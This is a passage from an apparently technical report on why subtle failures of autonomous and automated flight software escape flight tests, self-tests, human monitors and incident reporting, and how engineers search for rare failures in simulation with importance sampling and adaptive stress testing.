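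In May 2024 the project's AI flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). This one flight shows how far the Air Force trusted the aircraft while its safety pilots and limits were in place.

Tests of evading simulated missiles followed in autumn 2025, under the name Have Remy. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of policies in randomised simulators, and at least five of them flew in about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) reports over 100 test points and claims "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the AI pulled just under 6 g without the pilots needing to intervene.

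The participants told Aerospace America that they had expected most of the manoeuvres, but not the way the AI made one left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. The AI banked right and pushed, which also turns the aircraft left because pushing reverses the direction of the lift. The turn lifted the crew out of their seats. Human pilots tend to avoid such turns because people tolerate negative g badly. A policy avoids them only if its reward or its limits discourage them. With nobody on board, a drone could legitimately use the same turn to surprise an enemy, if its airframe can withstand it.

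Lockheed Martin also tested software that measures how closely a policy's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Those measurements would be the most useful evidence from the project, but the company's statement does not include them. The statement also omits how often a policy evaded its missile. The participants said that evasion was not the aim, and that in some scenarios it was impossible.

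### A live sensor in 2026

In April 2026, in an Air Force project called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A used its own infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet trainer. The AI completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project without intercepts, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which added an outside developer's software to the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules.

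The sensor matters more than the number of intercepts, because the earlier tests had used much more reliable information about the opponent:

| Tests | Flights | Opponent | Where the AI's information about it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12 | Simulated aircraft | Simulation |
| 2023 dogfights | 21 in all, probably including some from 2022 | Crewed F-16 | Data link between the two aircraft |
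| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | About 6 | Simulated missiles | Simulation |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 8 | T-38 jet trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes that previous tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that even in the dogfights, the F-16 and the X-62A exchanged data the whole time. An enemy would not report its position. Until HAVE HEAT, the flights therefore tested how well a learned controller flies when it has good information about its opponent, and gave very little evidence of how it copes with a misleading output.

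An infrared sensor can easily produce a subtle failure. It measures the direction of a heat source well, but a single passive sensor does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate the distance or get it from another source. That distance can be wrong but look reasonable, even when the direction is correct. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force explains how the X-62A obtained the distance to the T-38. They also don't say how many intercepts were attempted, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 27 successes. Nor do they give the definition of success, the tracking errors or the number of times a safety pilot took over.

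### Why so few flights say little about rare errors

Suppose, generously, that the AI attempted exactly 27 intercepts and completed them all. If it had failed one intercept in ten on average, the chance of 27 successes in a row would still have been

0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. For rarer errors, the test is almost blind. A flaw as rare as TaxiNet's runway stripe, which took 145 random runs on average to show up, would have about an 83 percent chance of staying hidden through 27 attempts.

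An error that occurs on average once in 100 hours of flying has about an 84 percent chance of not appearing in 17 hours.

These calculations also overstate the evidence from the X-62A flights, because they assume that every trial tested the same software. The 100,000 changed lines come to nearly 5,000 per flight, and Shield AI's engineers adjusted their policies between flights. Have Remy tested at least five policies in half a dozen flights. Changing the software quickly is a good way to fix the flaws that pilots notice. But a flight with last week's policy is only indirect evidence about this week's, because retraining can make a policy worse in situations it used to handle, as happened with TaxiNet.

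The reported tests took place around one base in the California desert, in scenarios that the crews chose in advance, so they were not a random sample of flying conditions either. Repeating similar intercepts 27 times gives much less information about how a controller would handle an unusual cloud background or a second aircraft nearby than 27 varied intercepts would.

Lockheed Martin's billions of simulated missions cover far more situations than the test flights do, so they are useful for finding policies that fail in only one simulated situation in a million. However, if the simulator uses the wrong control delay, every mission contains that error, and running more missions will not reveal it.

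## Why these failures go unnoticed

Self-tests, human monitoring and flight recorders can reveal errors in flight that simulation missed. They catch many faults but are much less effective against subtle failures. The accidents in this section involved conventional automation, and there is still little evidence about people who supervise learned components in flight.

### What a self-test can find

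Flight computers check their memory, power supply and sensor connections when they start up. In flight, they check that each value arrives on time, lies within a possible range and does not jump. An altimeter that reads 300 feet high passes all these checks. If the cause is a wrong reference pressure, there is also no broken part to find.

Self-tests of a neural network have the same limitation. A computer can confirm that the stored weights are the ones engineers loaded and that the output is between, say, −10 and 10 metres. TaxiNet would have passed both checks while it followed a stripe at the side of the runway. Engineers often rate a self-test by the share of hardware faults it detects, so a score of 99 percent doesn't indicate whether the training images have gaps.

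A warning system can also stay silent while every part of it works. On January 9, 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, while descending towards Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* conclude that the aircraft had probably picked up a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may not have been able to see. With its flaps and landing gear up, an EMB-120 normally stalls at an angle of attack of 18 degrees, and its stall warning activates at 10. Wind tunnel tests showed that the same type of wing section, with thin ice and a small ridge, can stall at 5 or 6 degrees, which is 4 or 5 degrees before the warning would activate.

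The aircraft rolled out of control before the warning activated. The 10-degree limit was correct only for a wing without ice, and no self-test checks whether the limit suits the wing's condition. On another turboprop family, the ATR 42 and 72, the warning threshold drops from 12.5 to 7.5 degrees when the crew turns on the anti-icing system, according to the NTSB. The lower threshold helps only if the crew knows it is in icing conditions.

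### Corrections that hide a growing problem

While a feedback controller has control movement to spare,

disturbance − correction ≈ 0

so the bank or heading that the crew watches hardly changes, and the problem appears only in the size of the correction. Once the controller reaches its limit, any further disturbance moves the aircraft. If the controller disconnects, the whole disturbance takes effect at once.

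On February 19, 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle and later flamed out. The stronger thrust on the left turned the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, which control roll. The autopilot turned the control wheel further and further left, to 22.9 degrees, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

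Over nearly three minutes, the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The captain's attitude indicator showed level wings or a very slight left bank. The control wheel showed the trend, but pilots do not routinely scan it, and his hands were not on it. He was watching the airspeed, which was falling. That made matters worse, because the force from a control surface depends on the square of the speed:

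deflection needed ≈ constant × thrust imbalance / speed²

By this rough rule, slowing from 254 to 240 knots calls for about 12 percent more deflection against the same imbalance.

After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled right and fell more than 31,000 feet before he regained control below the clouds. Two people were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

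During the fall, the captain's, first officer's and standby attitude indicators all showed the same extreme bank, with no failure flags. The two pilots still concluded that their instruments had failed. After minutes of apparently level flight, a triple failure seemed more plausible to them than an extreme bank. The NTSB thinks the instruments were right and the pilots were disoriented.

Comair's crew had far less time to notice. For the last 15 seconds before it disconnected, the autopilot turned the control wheel right while the aircraft banked left. The wheel moved no more than 10 degrees until about 8 seconds before the upset. Then the autopilot disconnected by itself, the ailerons moved rapidly to the left, and the aircraft rolled nearly upside down. The pilots reacted within a second, but it was too late to recover.

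In the Comair crash, the NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel. The crew of Westair flight 7233, another EMB-120 in ice, felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot. The plane dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. They had also switched on the inflatable boots that break ice off the wings, so the comparison is only suggestive. The NTSB named the FAA's icing standards and oversight, not the autopilot, as the probable cause of the Comair crash.

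One remedy is to show crews how much the autopilot is correcting. The NTSB recommended a simpler one, an audible warning whenever the bank angle exceeds the autopilot's limit, and also asked that turboprop crews fly by hand in icing conditions. None of these measures would expose a false altimeter reading, because the autopilot can hold the wrong altitude without making unusual corrections.

### People watching reliable automation

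In theory, a person can notice failures that the tests miss and the autopilot masks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people do this. Forty participants flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

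After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Some of these routines had low reliability, so a good record may not be the only reason people stop checking, and steady performance seems to matter too. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

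That last result is encouraging for supervisors whose only task is monitoring, but it comes from half-hour sessions with enough failures to measure, while flight software may work for years between errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also links complacency to competing tasks. It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not remove it.

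Flight tests show roughly how trust in automation grows. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests of a light aircraft that could fly itself from taxi to landing. In cruise, the automation always held its path more precisely than the test pilot, and the crew's trust slowly rose. The pilot held a hand over the disconnect switch during takeoff and moved it away once the aircraft was safely in the air.

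Only two pilots and three engineers took part, and they used videos and graphs afterwards to reconstruct how much they had trusted the automation. They based their judgments partly on the gap between the commanded and measured paths. This gap is a fair test of a control law, but it can be close to zero while the state estimate is wrong. The pilots sometimes took over during taxi just because the automation drove too gently for them, so a count of takeovers can include those caused by impatience as well as by errors.

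### One supervisor and 76 drones

Delivery companies want each remote pilot to supervise many aircraft. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied six pilots from the drone company Wing in hour-long simulations. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in one session and an average of 76 in the other. A computer model had predicted overload in both sessions, but measured workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between them. The pilots mostly understood the situation well.

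Six pilots from one company are too few to support Adams and colleagues' conclusion that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance. The team had calculated that its sample could detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

The weather task is more relevant to subtle failures. Partway through it, a line of text on the pilots' screen changed to report high winds or low cloud, without an alarm, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. They knew roughly when an update was due, but a few still had not paused when the researchers questioned them two to six minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change. The update was accurate and in plain view. A drone reporting a false position would presumably be harder to spot among 75 others, but the study did not include one.

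Other work on supervising several aircraft gives a mixed picture:

- NASA operators who supervised several simulated aircraft consistently told researchers that they could not monitor them all without relying more on automation, according to Aerospace America.
- Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots can supervise four aircraft even in complex situations.
- DRONELIFE (2026) reports research in which communication demands, rather than the number of drones, drove workload.
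- AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation that measured response times, delays, awareness and workload.

These findings may not conflict, since the aircraft and the pilots' duties differed. But workload is the wrong measure of whether a supervisor will notice a subtle failure. A supervisor's workload can be comfortable because nothing on the screen prompts a check. The NASA operators asked for more automation, which would free some of their attention but also give them more to trust without checking.

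Most recent work on learned systems applies only indirectly to flight. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) covers AI models in general. It reports that a model given a particular task can omit a hazard it would otherwise mention, and predicts that people who trust a high-scoring model will not notice the omission. The omissions were measured, but the prediction about people rests on older studies of complacency.

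### Whether alerts, training and explanations help

In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices monitored three or six simulated robots, one of which strayed from its route every five seconds. Explicit on-screen warnings tended to draw their attention, but the software could issue those warnings only because it had the robots' true positions. A drone that follows a false position appears on the map where it should be, so it triggers no warning.

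Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests a way to train people. If varying the automation's reliability keeps them alert, instructors could insert false readings into simulator sessions at irregular intervals. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how well people detected failures while the reliability was changing, not whether they stayed alert after a long run without errors.

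Explanations can help if people have time to use them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an invented case in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. A controller who cannot understand the recommendation in time may ignore it or accept it anyway. The example is a way to find risks during design and is not based on measurements. An explanation computed from a false altitude would also be wrong and might make the altitude more convincing.

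### Errors that leave no record

An error that nobody notices in flight may still be recorded in the data, but investigations usually begin after damage or injury. Suppose a wrong altitude occurs on one flight in 1,000 and causes a crash in one case in 200. Over 200,000 flights, there would be about 200 errors and one crash. If only the crash is investigated, the error seems 200 times rarer than it is and seems to cause a crash every time.

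On November 18, 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable and damaged its propellers after making a delivery in Waco, Texas. Amazon self-reported the incident and the FAA looked into it, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING. If the drone had missed the cable by a foot, probably nobody outside Amazon would have heard about it.

The legal thresholds for reporting differ between the United States and Europe. The FAA's Part 107, which covers many small commercial drones, requires a report after a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A separate federal rule requires operators to notify the NTSB of accidents and certain incidents, including a flight-control malfunction and the complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. The display rule doesn't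 apply when the displays stay on but show wrong values.

European Union rules require more reporting. Operators of certified aircraft must report events that may pose a significant safety risk, explicitly including faulty indications that mislead the crew. They can report a faulty indication only if someone notices it was wrong. Small drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration are mostly exempt unless someone dies or is seriously injured, or a crewed aircraft is involved. Military test aircraft such as the X-62A fall outside both civil systems.

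Many airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights, a practice called flight-data monitoring. European rules require it for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, while American programmes are voluntary. Software searches the recordings for events such as a steep bank or an unusually fast approach. It can also find some subtle failures, because the aircraft's true state may become known later. If an altimeter shows 800 feet at touchdown on a runway 500 feet above sea level, it was reading 300 feet high. The recordings from China Airlines 006 also contained the wheel movement that the captain had missed.

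Checking a recorded state estimate for errors requires a second source of data. If the recorder stores only the estimate, the recording contains the same error. The recorder's own sensors can also be wrong, and the NTSB found that the FAA's inspection procedure for EMB-120 recorders let existing faults go undetected. To find out that a camera-based network was following a shadow, engineers would need its images as well as its outputs. At ten images a second, TaxiNet's small images would fill nearly 8 gigabytes an hour without compression.

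Failures can go unnoticed even when they are recorded, because people misread the records. FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes six icing incidents involving the EMB-120 between 1989 and 1995, before the Comair crash, all with unexpected losses of speed and roll upsets. The agency officially attributed them to crews who had not switched on the de-icing boots. A year before the crash, a draft report by one of its engineers had also raised the late stall warning and the use of the autopilot in ice. After the accident, the FAA said the draft did not reflect its official views.

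### Compared with the crew

These failures do not mean that aircraft would be safer without automation. People also make errors, some of which go unnoticed. The Comair crew accepted an instruction to slow to 150 knots with the flaps retracted, although most of the airline's guidance pointed to 160 or 170. Software with a minimum speed would have rejected the instruction, but the limit has to be right. A limit of 160 knots would have left a thin margin, because the aircraft began to show signs of trouble at about 156. Software also does not get tired, whereas the captain of China Airlines 006 was flying when he would normally have been asleep.

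A fair comparison between automation and the crew it assists or replaces should count uncorrected errors as well as total errors. Suppose a crew sets a wrong altitude on one approach in 10,000 and catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. One approach in 100,000 then goes ahead with the error. If software makes the mistake on one approach in 50,000 and nothing catches it, the software makes a fifth as many errors as the crew but leaves twice as many uncorrected. With a monitor that caught three-quarters of the software's errors, one approach in 200,000 would go ahead with the error, half the crew's rate.

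These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get. A pilot who corrects a wrong altitude setting within seconds seldom files a report, so nobody has a good count of the mistakes that crews make and catch.

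## How rare failures are searched for in simulation

Engineers search for rare flight software failures in simulation because measuring how often they occur in real flights would take far too long. Simulation also makes subtle failures easier to detect. A simulator holds the aircraft's true position, so a test program can compare it with the flight software's state estimate on every run and flag errors that nobody would notice in flight.

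Most of the results here come from two aircraft systems, a collision-avoidance system and a route-planning program. Neither contains a neural network, but in several of the methods the testing software has a learned component.

### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If a high rate would make a clean record very unlikely, the clean record is evidence against that rate. With the usual cut-off of 5 percent, the highest rate still compatible with the record is given by

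e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the AI in the X-62A had flown its first 17 hours without any error, the statistical rule of three would still put the upper bound on its error rate at 3/17 per hour, or about one error every six hours.

By the same rule, engineers need 30 million failure-free hours to show that a failure occurs no more than once in 10 million hours, the usual limit for a hazardous failure condition. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 100 years to fly that many. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a change to the software in principle resets the count.

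*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year. If they all carried the same software, they could collect 30 million hours in about five months. But the test is meant to decide whether the software should enter service, and collecting the hours this way would require putting it in service first.

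Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers running 10,000 copies of such a system at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing errors as they appear does not make testing practical either. For one test program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate at which errors became rarer and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a trend through six data points, but even if it were a thousand times too high, finding the last error would take 340 years.

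Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the software, they derived

chance of t more failure-free hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the next ten have a 99 percent chance of being clean too, but the next 1,000 have only a 50 percent chance.

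They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters on one aircraft, but 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year accumulate about 340 years of running time. A hundred such faults would therefore cause about seven errors a year across the fleet.

### Plain random simulation

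The simplest search simulates many flights. For each one, a computer picks the wind, the sensor noise and the behaviour of other aircraft at random, then checks whether the flight ended in a failure. The share of flights that fail estimates the failure probability, provided that the random conditions resemble those of real flying.

For collision avoidance, the draws come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are near each other. Katz and colleagues describe American models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The model has to preserve relationships between quantities such as altitude and speed. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so drawing the two independently would produce encounters that rarely happen in real flight.

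The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures turn up. If a failure has probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, and the typical error of the estimate is

1 / √(Np)

Estimating a failure probability with an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, that takes about a billion runs, which matches the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). A simple simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would take 12 days. One that renders camera images and takes 30 seconds per run would take about 950 years on a single computer.

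Random simulation works well when failures are not too rare, as in comparisons of collision-avoidance systems. Most airliners carry TCAS, which uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up a penalty for each possible manoeuvre in a large table calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold.

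In about 75 million simulated encounters reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These are probabilities per encounter, not per flight hour, and most flights have no such encounter.

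*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Random simulation can do all three, but slowly, and faster methods usually specialise.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling speeds up the estimate of the probability. The computer deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. In the notation that Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use, the estimate is

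(1/n) × sum of f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is the set of conditions in one run, and f(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those conditions is p(x) in real flying and q(x) in the simulation. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run.

Suppose a strong gust occurs on one landing in 10,000, and an automatic landing system runs off the runway in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise. The true failure probability is 1 in 50,000. In 1,000 random runs, there is a 98 percent chance of seeing no failure. Now let the simulator include a gust in half of the runs:

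| Condition | Probability in real flying | Probability in simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gust | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| No strong gust | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 |

Of 1,000 runs, about 500 have a gust and about 100 fail. The estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000, which is correct. Random simulation would need about 5 million runs to be equally precise.

The example works because the engineers knew that gusts were the problem. Suppose the landing system also misreads an unusual runway marking on one landing in 20,000, with or without a gust. The true failure probability is then 7 in 100,000. About 500 runs have no gust, and most likely none of them includes the marking, so the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000, less than a third of the true value. If one of them does include it, that single failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200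 in 100,000, nearly 30 times the true value.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of this problem, in which the method misses less likely kinds of failure and gives a biased estimate. By the rule of three, the 500 clean runs without a gust are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent in those conditions, which is 300 times the estimate.

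Much of the research is therefore about choosing q. The best possible choice would produce only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real flying, but engineers would have to know all the failures already. Methods approximate it in several ways:

- The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts q towards them and repeats.
- *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of the simulator to find promising conditions before spending time on full runs.
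- *Enhanced Importance Sampling* trains a generative model that turns simple random numbers into realistic disturbances, and then searches among the simple numbers. Its tests included a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of runs. Such a bound accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in p, the probabilities assumed for real flight.

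### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. It uses reinforcement learning, but the learning agent controls the disturbances instead of the aircraft:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft converging.
2. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft.
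3. The system under test responds as it would in flight.
4. At the end of the run, the agent receives a score and adjusts its choices for the next run.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the score is

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − miss distance

The miss distance, which is how far the run was from a failure, affects the score only if no failure occurred. It guides the agent toward failures, because a run that misses by 600 feet scores better than one that misses by 2,000. Once the agent has found a failure, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one.

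The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Suppose one violent gust, with a probability of 1 in a million, leads to a collision, and so do three mild gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The mild gusts have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000. Their score is −9.0, compared with −13.8 for the violent gust, so the agent chooses the mild gusts. Without this term, it would probably choose implausibly violent weather.

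Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X that the FAA had supplied as sealed programs, so they could not read the programs' internal state. Their agent instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same flight, the agent could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

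Lee and colleagues started from situations that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the agent then chose how the pilots flew, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters don't prove safety, because the search may have missed a failure.

The details of the failures were more useful than their number. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. In one of these, the system told the higher aircraft to climb, but it was already below the other by the time its pilot responded. Other failures involved very fast turns, or pilots who first did the opposite of what the system advised. Most of these combinations are very rare in real flying.

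ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that in effect decide which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In some three-aircraft encounters, however, all three received conflicting messages. The system told them all to hold the same vertical speed, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The failure was subtle because every unit was working and every instruction looked normal. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

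Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths where ACAS X failed and TCAS succeeded, and 39 where the reverse happened. This kind of comparison is useful after a software update because it can show what the new version does worse, even if it is safer overall.

### Two waypoints 486 feet apart

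In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the method to ordinary route-planning software, a trajectory predictor from a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor turns a list of waypoints into a path of straight lines and arcs, which the guidance software uses to command the autopilot.

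The agent chose waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A run counted as a failure if the length of an arc disagreed by more than 10 feet with the length implied by its radius and angle. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Real routes from a navigation database | 0 |
| Random waypoints | 5 |
| Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method | 24 |
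| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

Many failures occurred when the same waypoint appeared twice in a row. Adaptive stress testing also found some failures that the other methods missed, where two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predictor returned an arc that continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

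Many of the 4,394 failures differ only slightly, because the agent is designed to return to a failure once it has found one, so there are fewer separate faults than failures. Random simulation also found its first failure quickly, after 128 runs compared with the agent's 61. The main benefit of the agent's search was finding failures caused by nearly identical waypoints, which an engineer who had fixed only exact duplicates would have missed.

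Moss and colleagues did not test whether the rest of the flight management system would have caught the bad arc. The real routes produced no failures, so by the rule of three the failure rate on routes like those is probably below 0.06 percent. But a pilot or an air traffic controller can change a route in flight, and a database of published routes represents the resulting combinations poorly.

### Generating many different failures

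An agent that keeps returning to one failure can miss the others, a problem called mode collapse. Newer methods train a generative model to produce varied failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) does this for cars at a four-way intersection. The most informative comparison so far also comes from research on driving.

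In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The ACAS X tests did not include this kind of disturbance.

One of their methods uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples resembling its training data. They started with 500 random sequences of position errors, kept the 30 percent that brought the vehicles closest together, and trained the model on those. They then drew new sequences from the model and repeated the process, so the sequences gradually became more dangerous.

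| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 2 cents |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | 52 cents |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion model in this table, but they mostly followed one pattern and required much less likely errors. Its 94.6 percent mostly reflects how hard the agent pushed the simulation toward a collision. Braking could not have prevented four of the diffusion model's nine collisions. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

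They also looked for common patterns in 300 of the stress-testing failures. The failures fell into three main groups, and errors in the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors. A pattern like this is more useful to an engineer than 300 separate recordings. When they moved the other vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in either direction, the agent still caused a collision in every run.

The truck result suggests that such methods can find failures in mature commercial software where random simulation finds none. It is only indirect evidence about aircraft, which move in three dimensions and usually have different sensors. Engineers who want to apply the methods to aircraft can now use the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which covers failure search, probability estimation, mathematical proof and monitoring in operation.

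### Failures the simulator cannot produce

The main objection to all these methods is that they can find only failures the simulator can represent. In Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X, the sensors had no noise, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a false altitude. A simulator could find the fault that brought down Aurora's air taxi only if it modeled an airframe that vibrates and passes the vibration to the flight controller. Finding Ingenuity's fault would require modeling a camera that can lose a picture and mislabel every later one. Engineers who had thought of either fault would probably have fixed the design before simulating it.

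Simulators can also produce failures that would not happen in reality. In some of the ACAS X failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or descended towards a nearby aircraft. The simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots would normally have received. False failures like these are easier to deal with than failures the simulator misses, because engineers can study them and dismiss them.

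The search results also depend on the assumed probabilities. Lee and colleagues treated the disturbances at different time steps as independent, which is reasonable for random noise but badly wrong for many subtle failures. If a sensor error of a certain size has a probability of 1 in 20 at each step and persists for 100 steps, the independence assumption implies a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰ for the whole sequence, so the agent will avoid it. But a wrong reference pressure produces this kind of persistent error from a single mistake, perhaps on one flight in 10,000. Engineers can correct the problem by letting the agent choose a constant offset or a drift at the start of the run, with its own probability, but only if they anticipate that kind of error.

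Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. If there is a 1 percent chance that one of these hides a serious failure, that chance remains even after a billion clean runs.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real flight computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor signals. This can reveal delays, lost messages and rounding differences that a purely software test leaves out. It usually runs in real time, so it is too slow to search for rare failures, but engineers can use it to replay failures found by a faster search. The sensors are often still simulated, so a frozen vane or a lidar that registers rain as the ground appears only if someone has programmed that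 fault.

Simulated camera images need a separate check. A common measure of realism compares the average and spread of the features that a neural network extracts from real and simulated images. A good score means the two sets are similar overall, but they may still differ in a small detail that misleads a particular network. The runway stripe that drew TaxiNet off course would barely affect the score if it appeared in one image in 500. A more direct test is to photograph a real runway, simulate the same view in the same light, and compare the tested network's errors on the two images. This is slow and covers only the places and conditions photographed.

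The most convincing reply is to compare the simulator with real flights. Katz and colleagues report that the team developing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The flights also uncovered several performance problems. But the aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the flights produced the least data on the close encounters that matter most.

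After extensive simulation, a nine-month trial of the system on ordinary flights across the United States led to further changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too few recorded flights to build a good encounter model, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgment.

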